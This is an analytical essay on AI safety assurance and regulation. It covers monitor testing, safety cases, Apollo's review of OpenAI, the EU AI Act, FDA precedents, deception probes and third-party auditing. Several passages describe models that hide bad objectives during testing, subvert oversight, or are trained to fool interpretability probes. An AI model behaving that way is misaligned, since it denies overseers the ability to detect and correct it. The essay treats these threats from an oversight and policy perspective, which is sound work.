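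A more demanding test would use incidents that the monitors' builders had never seen. A separate team could train models to misbehave in different ways, mix their transcripts with ordinary ones, and count how many of the misbehaving models' transcripts the monitors catch. Anthropic's audits of models with planted faults and OpenAI's attacks on its own containment are a start. Neither company claims that its controls would catch everything. Anthropic states that building tests that reliably expose every failure before release is an unsolved problem, and gives this as one reason for monitoring models continuously.

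### Safety cases as an aspiration

In its guidelines, OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings complexity that nobody has dealt with before. A safety case for an RL run can list the controls in the table above, but no one knows how often each control fails, or how often they fail together.

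The guidelines partly meet what Feakins and colleagues asked for, because they would require the safety case before RL training starts. thezvi did not know whether the guidelines would be enough, but thought that fully implementing them would put the industry "miles ahead" of its present state.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has argued that AI companies are unlikely to produce high-assurance safety cases, at least if very powerful AI arrives soon. Such a case would have to show convincingly that the remaining risk is very low. The methods for showing this may not exist in time, and a company that waits for better evidence may fall behind one that does not. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI similarly described its own pause as a competitive disadvantage that it accepted without knowing whether other laboratories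 applied comparable standards.

The events of 2026 mostly support Greenblatt's argument. OpenAI and Anthropic were willing to stop some of their training for weeks, which sceptics might not have expected. But a high-assurance case could require waiting for years, and OpenAI resumed training with better containment and monitoring but without proof that its models were aligned. A modest safety case can still be worth writing if it gives a senior reviewer a clear reason to use the veto, though its usefulness will depend on whether anyone ever exercises that veto.

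Outsiders have begun to examine some of the claims. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, as thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes. Six people from Apollo will work inside the company for four months and assess four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert oversight.
2. Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
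3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

These are close to the premises that a safety case for training would need. Apollo will see training data, intermediate versions of models and the monitoring systems. It will publish its conclusions and list the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. thezvi welcomes the arrangement but points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to give evaluators the same access as employees.

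OpenAI has also proposed requiring developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models cross agreed levels of ability. It wants the criteria for the first level to focus on whether people can still monitor the models, because it finds that monitoring gets harder as ability grows. It would measure ability partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The figures it has published come from its internal code, which outsiders can't check, and its chief scientist concedes that they are hard to compare between laboratories.

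Monitorability is a sensible basis for the first limit because many of the other controls depend on it. If monitorability drops as much in later models as it did in Astra, a strict version of the rule could stop OpenAI's own training. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the rule.

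## The EU AI Act and other laws that examine a developer's procedures

The European Union's AI Act already has regulators to enforce it, unlike OpenAI's proposed limits. The Act entered into force in August 2024. It bans a few uses of AI, sets detailed rules for "high-risk" systems, and places separate duties on the developers of general-purpose models. It requires some testing, but most of the required evidence, such as risk assessments, written procedures and records, is about how a company works.

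### A recruitment tool under the Act

Suppose a company sells a program that ranks job applicants. The Act treats the program as high-risk because it affects people's access to work. A regulator could check directly whether the program ranks women below equally qualified men in a set of test applications. It is much harder to check whether it rejects good applicants in real use, because employers never see how the people they turned away would have done the job.

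The company, which the Act calls the provider, first has to identify how the program could foreseeably harm people, for example by marking down applicants who took time off to raise children. It then has to reduce those risks and test the program against measures it chose beforehand. The training data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and the program must keep logs and allow a person to oversee it. The provider describes the design, the data and the test results in its technical documentation.

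The provider also needs a quality management system, a set of written procedures for designing and testing the program, correcting faults and assigning responsibility. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, lets all small and medium-sized companies use a simplified version that was previously open only to the smallest.

The next step is conformity assessment, in which a provider or outside body establishes that a product meets the legal requirements. The provider of a recruitment tool does this itself. *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, as published by Mishcon de Reya, requires the provider to check its quality management system, examine its documentation to decide whether the tool meets the requirements, and verify its design and development process. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the tool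 and registers it in an EU database. No outsider has to examine the tool before employers start using it, although national authorities can demand the documents later and the provider must report serious incidents.

Other systems follow different routes, which the European Commission's *Article 43* page sets out.

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Recruitment, education, credit scoring and most other stand-alone uses | The provider |
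| Biometrics, such as face recognition, if the provider has fully applied the official standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Biometrics, if the standards are missing or the provider applied only part of them | A notified body |
| AI in a product that already has its own safety law, such as a medical device | Whoever that law requires, often a notified body |

A notified body is an organisation, often a private company, that a national government has approved to carry out assessments. Under the AI Act, it can ask for the training data and further tests. If it has exhausted other reasonable ways of checking, it can also ask for access to the trained model. The provider usually chooses which notified body to hire.

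Self-assessment relies on the assumption that a provider following these procedures will find the faults in its product and won't hide them. The Commission can later require outside assessment for recruitment tools and other stand-alone uses, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies to carry out the assessments.

### Standards that arrived late

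The Act's requirements are broad. A high-risk system must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example. European standards organisations are therefore writing harmonised standards, which are technical documents that turn the legal requirements into specific tests and procedures. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the requirements it covers, unless they can show otherwise.

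This presumption of conformity makes the law easier to follow and enforce, but it gives the people who write the standards great influence over what counts as safe. If they overlook a kind of discrimination, every provider that follows the standard may overlook it too.

The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education, credit and law enforcement, were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay because the standards were missing and member states had been slow to designate authorities and assessment bodies. CADE's *EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* describes an early version of the proposal, in which the Commission could start a compliance period once standards or other help were ready. This period would have been six months for stand-alone systems and a year for AI in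 regulated products.

Lawmakers instead chose fixed dates, which Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* lists as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products. If the standards are still not ready, the Commission can adopt binding "common specifications". It was also planning non-binding guidelines as a stopgap, according to CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*.

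There were good reasons for the delay, since companies lacked notified bodies to hire. But until the rules start, recruitment tools can still be sold without meeting the high-risk requirements. Tools already on the market by then generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, which rewards companies for launching early. Laws on discrimination and data protection still apply, but no one has to collect the evidence that the Act was meant to produce. Waymo also put its cars into service before anyone had established how safe they were, but it at least had to report its crashes.

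### Computing power as a sign of risk

For general-purpose models, the Act uses the amount of computing in training to decide which developers have the heaviest duties. It presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (additions, multiplications and similar calculations). A common estimate for a language model is

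C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four to work out how the parameters should change. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁵, and the heavier duties apply.

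The number of operations is a procedural substitute, since it doesn't directly measure harm. Its main advantage is that the developer can estimate it before training begins. It also doesn't depend on how skilfully anyone tests the model, and a model can't lower it by deliberately doing badly on tests.

The linking assumption is that models trained with more computing are more dangerous. This is broadly true of general-purpose models built at about the same time, with important exceptions. By the same formula, the models in *Deep Ignorance* took about 2.3 × 10²² operations each, about 1/440 of the threshold, and their developers still had reason to keep hazardous biology out of them. Training methods also improve. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, a model as capable as one that took 10²⁵ operations in 2024 would take a quarter of that in 2026, which is below the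 threshold. Models can also do better by computing for longer when they answer, and the training total doesn't include that computing.

The Act provides ways to correct some of these errors. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it doesn't pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk or change the threshold. The amount of computing used in training is therefore a sensible way to choose which models to examine first, but it would be a poor measure of whether those models are safe, because it doesn't change when a developer adds or removes safeguards.

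Article 55 requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to test it, including by attacking it as an adversary would. The developer must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the risks include chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control.

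Companies can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Companies that follow its safety chapter write a framework for managing these risks and report on each model before it goes on the market. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code, and Meta refused (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Meta must still meet the legal duties and show in some other way that it does.

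### The Commission's first questions

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. Stan writes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

The power to evaluate models lets the Commission check developers' claims directly. However, the evaluation unit had only 36 staff in July, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). By comparison, Anthropic needed information from hundreds of people to write its pilot report on sabotage risk. In the Digital Omnibus, the European Union called on the Commission to give the office enough permanent staff with the right expertise.

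The office began by sending companies formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some requests concerned security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the answers are insufficient, the office can carry out its own evaluation.

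By November the Commission was also asking OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It asked how many had occurred, whether they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. The companies hold nearly all the evidence needed to answer these questions. According to an open letter that Uuk summarises, the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and the EU should be able to verify claims about computing and test results itself. The Cruise case supports that argument, because Cruise chose what to show the regulator.

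### The FDA's attempt to approve companies

The FDA once tried to rely even more heavily on company procedures. In 2017 it began a pilot programme for medical software called Pre-Cert. Developers may update an app every few weeks, while FDA reviews can take months, so the agency proposed to assess the company instead of each product. It chose nine participants, including Apple, Samsung, Roche and several smaller firms.

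Under Pre-Cert, the FDA planned to judge each company on patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and a proactive culture. A company that did well could release lower-risk software without a review, or riskier software after a shorter one. The agency would then use data from real patients to check whether the products worked, so the program combined process control with deferred verification.

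In its final report in September 2022, the FDA concluded that the approach was not practical under its existing legal powers and that a new system would require Congress to change the law. Trusting a manufacturer did not give the agency legal grounds to exempt its products from the ordinary rules. The agency had also struggled to collect comparable information from companies taking part voluntarily. To stay within the law, it had tested the approach on products going through a route for new types of device, and few products were eligible.

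The pilot therefore never showed whether companies that score well on such an appraisal make safer software. It is plausible that they do, but far from certain. A company with excellent procedures for a fitness tracker may know little about detecting a dangerous heart rhythm, and Boeing's decades of experience did not prevent the flaws in MCAS.

In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve predetermined change control plans, a narrower idea, and the agency issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices two years later. A company submits the plan with its device, describing the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what could go wrong. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission.

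For a program that looks for signs of a stroke in brain scans, the plan might allow the company to retrain it on images from a new scanner, provided that the new version still finds at least 90% of strokes in a fixed set of test scans. Using the program to look for tumours would fall outside the plan and need a new review. The AI Act has a similar rule for systems that keep learning after they go on sale. Changes that the provider specified in the original assessment don't trigger a new assessment.

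Change plans are easier to defend than Pre-Cert because the FDA has examined the device and knows what test each new version must pass. The company still has to run the test honestly, and the test scans must resemble those of the patients. The method is much less suitable for frontier models, since a new model may have abilities that nobody could have listed in the plan.

### Fragile assurance

Some laws on frontier AI deal with properties for which no adequate test exists. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that governments increasingly expect evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, won't escape control and can't cause a catastrophe. Behavioural tests can't provide this evidence, because a model may hide a bad objective during testing. Seth and Sankarapu accept that such tests are often good enough for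 bias, for robustness to specified inputs, and for showing that a model has an ability.

Even a true safety claim is "fragile" if an independent party can't repeat the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is of a kind that can't support the claim.

To find out how common the problem is, Seth and Sankarapu examined 21 laws, guidelines and company policies. For each, they compared the model access that its accepted evidence seems to require with the access that outside evaluators normally get. They rated a document green if evaluators could already do the check, amber if special arrangements might make it possible, and red if the necessary access wasn't in regular use.

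| Rating | Documents |
|---|---|
| Red | 3: the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, California's SB 53, and SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed |
| Amber | 16, including Article 55 of the AI Act and its Code of Practice |
| Partly green | 1: Singapore's AI Verify, which mostly covers properties that people can test |
| No rating | 1: a United Nations resolution |

Much of this coding is a matter of judgement, and the paper describes it as partly normative. Only four of the 21 entries were checked against the original legal text. The table lists the same access requirements for SB 53 and Article 55 but colours them differently, and the discussion mentions four red entries although the table has three. The paper also says SB 53 has no civil penalties, although the law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. The ratings are therefore useful as examples but not reliable enough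 to use as statistics.

Article 55 requires a developer to assess and reduce systemic risks, which it can do without proving that its model has no hidden goal, so the claim that laws "demand proof" also goes too far. Seth and Sankarapu recognise that a company may comply with a law even though nobody can verify the safety claim. Customers and politicians may then mistake compliance for evidence of a property that no one has established.

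Their remedy begins with the wording of laws, which should state what each kind of evidence can show and treat hidden objectives differently from properties that people can test. They also want outside evaluators to look inside models, and propose a trial with three kinds of evidence:

1. a linear probe, a simple formula that uses a model's internal activations to predict whether it is, for example, responding to a dangerous request
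2. activation patching, which replaces some activations with those from another input to find out which parts of the model matter
3. a comparison of the model before and after safety training

An evaluator would repeat the developer's analyses on a sealed computer, with a fixed computing budget such as one day on a single H100 chip, and publish the result even if the analyses failed. The probe would have to score at least 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In earlier research, probes scored 0.96 to 0.999 on realistic tests of deception, catching 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones.

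Even a probe that good would raise mostly false alarms if deception were rare. If one answer in 1,000 were deceptive, then among 100,000 answers the probe would catch 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and wrongly flag about 1,000 honest ones, so fewer than one flag in ten would be correct.

Seth and Sankarapu think the trial is already feasible for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but only partly feasible for the largest. They also warn that a developer could train a model to produce the expected internal patterns. More fundamentally, the trial covers only claims that an evaluator can test on examples, such as that a model refuses to help make a biological weapon. It would give better evidence for those claims but would not show that a model has no hidden objectives, which is the problem their paper starts with.

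### What twelve companies have promised

SB 53 and the Code of Practice both require developers to write a safety framework, and much of their effect depends on what developers put in it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 developers on 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

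Scores were especially low for "assurance processes", the methods a company would use to show that a very capable model is safe when security and safeguards against misuse are not enough. OpenAI scored highest at 30%, nine companies scored 10% or less, and the median was 6%. None of the 12 companies promised not to interfere with the findings of outside evaluators.

These scores measure how detailed a company's written commitments are, so they may be too low for a company that does more than it promises and too high for one that does less. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to sharing test results. Stelling and colleagues work for SaferAI, which helped the Emirati company G42 write the framework that came third. They also scored a version of Anthropic's policy that the company has since replaced.

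A company that adopted the best commitment from any of the 12 on every criterion would score 54%, so most could improve by adopting commitments that others have already made. But Stelling and colleagues found many phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", and a regulator would find it very hard to prove that a company broke a promise to consider something.

### State laws and a White House accord

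California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies mainly to large companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a safety framework, report on new models, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The state can fine a company for breaking its own framework. The law requires companies to describe how they use outside evaluators but doesn't require them to hire any. SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required outside audits.

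Other bills were meant to create a profession of AI auditors. The 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. California's AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Illinois's SB 315 also deals with outside audits of frontier developers.

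The federal government has preferred a voluntary agreement. In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Nobody can enforce the accord in court, and its value will depend on what the companies let the auditors see and publish.

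*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes in more detail what an audit should involve. Auditors would have access to confidential information and would examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. Each report would state the conditions under which its conclusions hold and would lapse when those conditions changed.

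The proposal has four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The next requires more access and a broader look at the company, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible, so an auditor's approval still depends partly on the company's honesty.

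### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans into securities and paid credit-rating agencies to grade them. If an agency hesitated to give its top grade, the bank could take its business to a competitor. Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, argues that AI auditors would face the same temptation to be lenient to keep clients. He is criticising a plan from the non-profit Fathom that is similar to SB 813. Under the plan, the government would license private auditors, and developers that passed their audits would gain some protection from liability.

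The government had approved the rating agencies too, so a licence alone doesn't make an auditor strict. A strict agency would have lost customers immediately, while the penalty for leniency came years later and was too small to threaten the firm. Scholl adds that buyers' incentives may be worse with AI. People who buy a building usually want it to meet the fire code, but a company buying an AI system may prefer a lenient auditor if other people would bear most of the harm.

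Supporters of auditing know about this problem. Fathom's plan would let the government withdraw an auditor's licence if the developers it certified failed to meet safety standards. Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of auditors' financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods before staff move between auditors and developers. They also want a body to oversee auditors, modelled on the one the United States created for accountants after the Enron scandal, and call for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI and might gain from more auditing, though that doesn't make the safeguards less useful.

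A regulator could also assign auditors at random. Scholl objects that this would remove the competition meant to make auditors improve. However, a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, suggests that random assignment may be worth that loss. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan report in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) that the auditors commonly recorded emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher.

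For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the factories polluted less. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Still, it is strong evidence that auditors behave very differently when the audited company no longer chooses and pays them.

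Copying this for AI would be harder, since only a few organisations can evaluate frontier models and their skills differ. Two competent teams may also disagree about whether a model is scheming, whereas a factory's emissions are easy to measure again. Paying auditors from a common fund avoids both problems and could begin much sooner.

### Safety or paperwork

Checking procedures can make people safer. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) studied workplace inspections that California had assigned at random. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces compared with similar ones that weren't inspected, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. These inspectors visited the sites and could see an unguarded machine, which is a more direct check than reading a company's safety manual.

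A check of a company's procedures can fail badly, as it did with the French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse. Under EU law, a notified body, TÜV Rheinland, assessed the company's quality system. TÜV visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and never examined the business records or had the implants tested. In 2010 French inspectors discovered that the company had been using cheap industrial silicone in implants that hundreds of thousands of women had received.

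The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or test products, unless they had evidence that something might be wrong. A medical device law the EU passed that year requires surprise audits at least once every five years, with tests of product samples. The AI Act also provides for periodic audits where a notified body has assessed a system, but doesn't explicitly require surprise audits.

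The AI Office could similarly use its power to evaluate models to repeat a random sample of the tests in a developer's report. As with spot checks on training records, repeating 29 tests would probably expose a developer that had falsified one in ten results, provided that the office could recognise a false one. A small team might manage this for a few leading companies, and the chance of being checked would give all of them a reason to report carefully. Repeating tests would not help with hidden goals, because a model could behave deceptively in both the developer's test and the office's.
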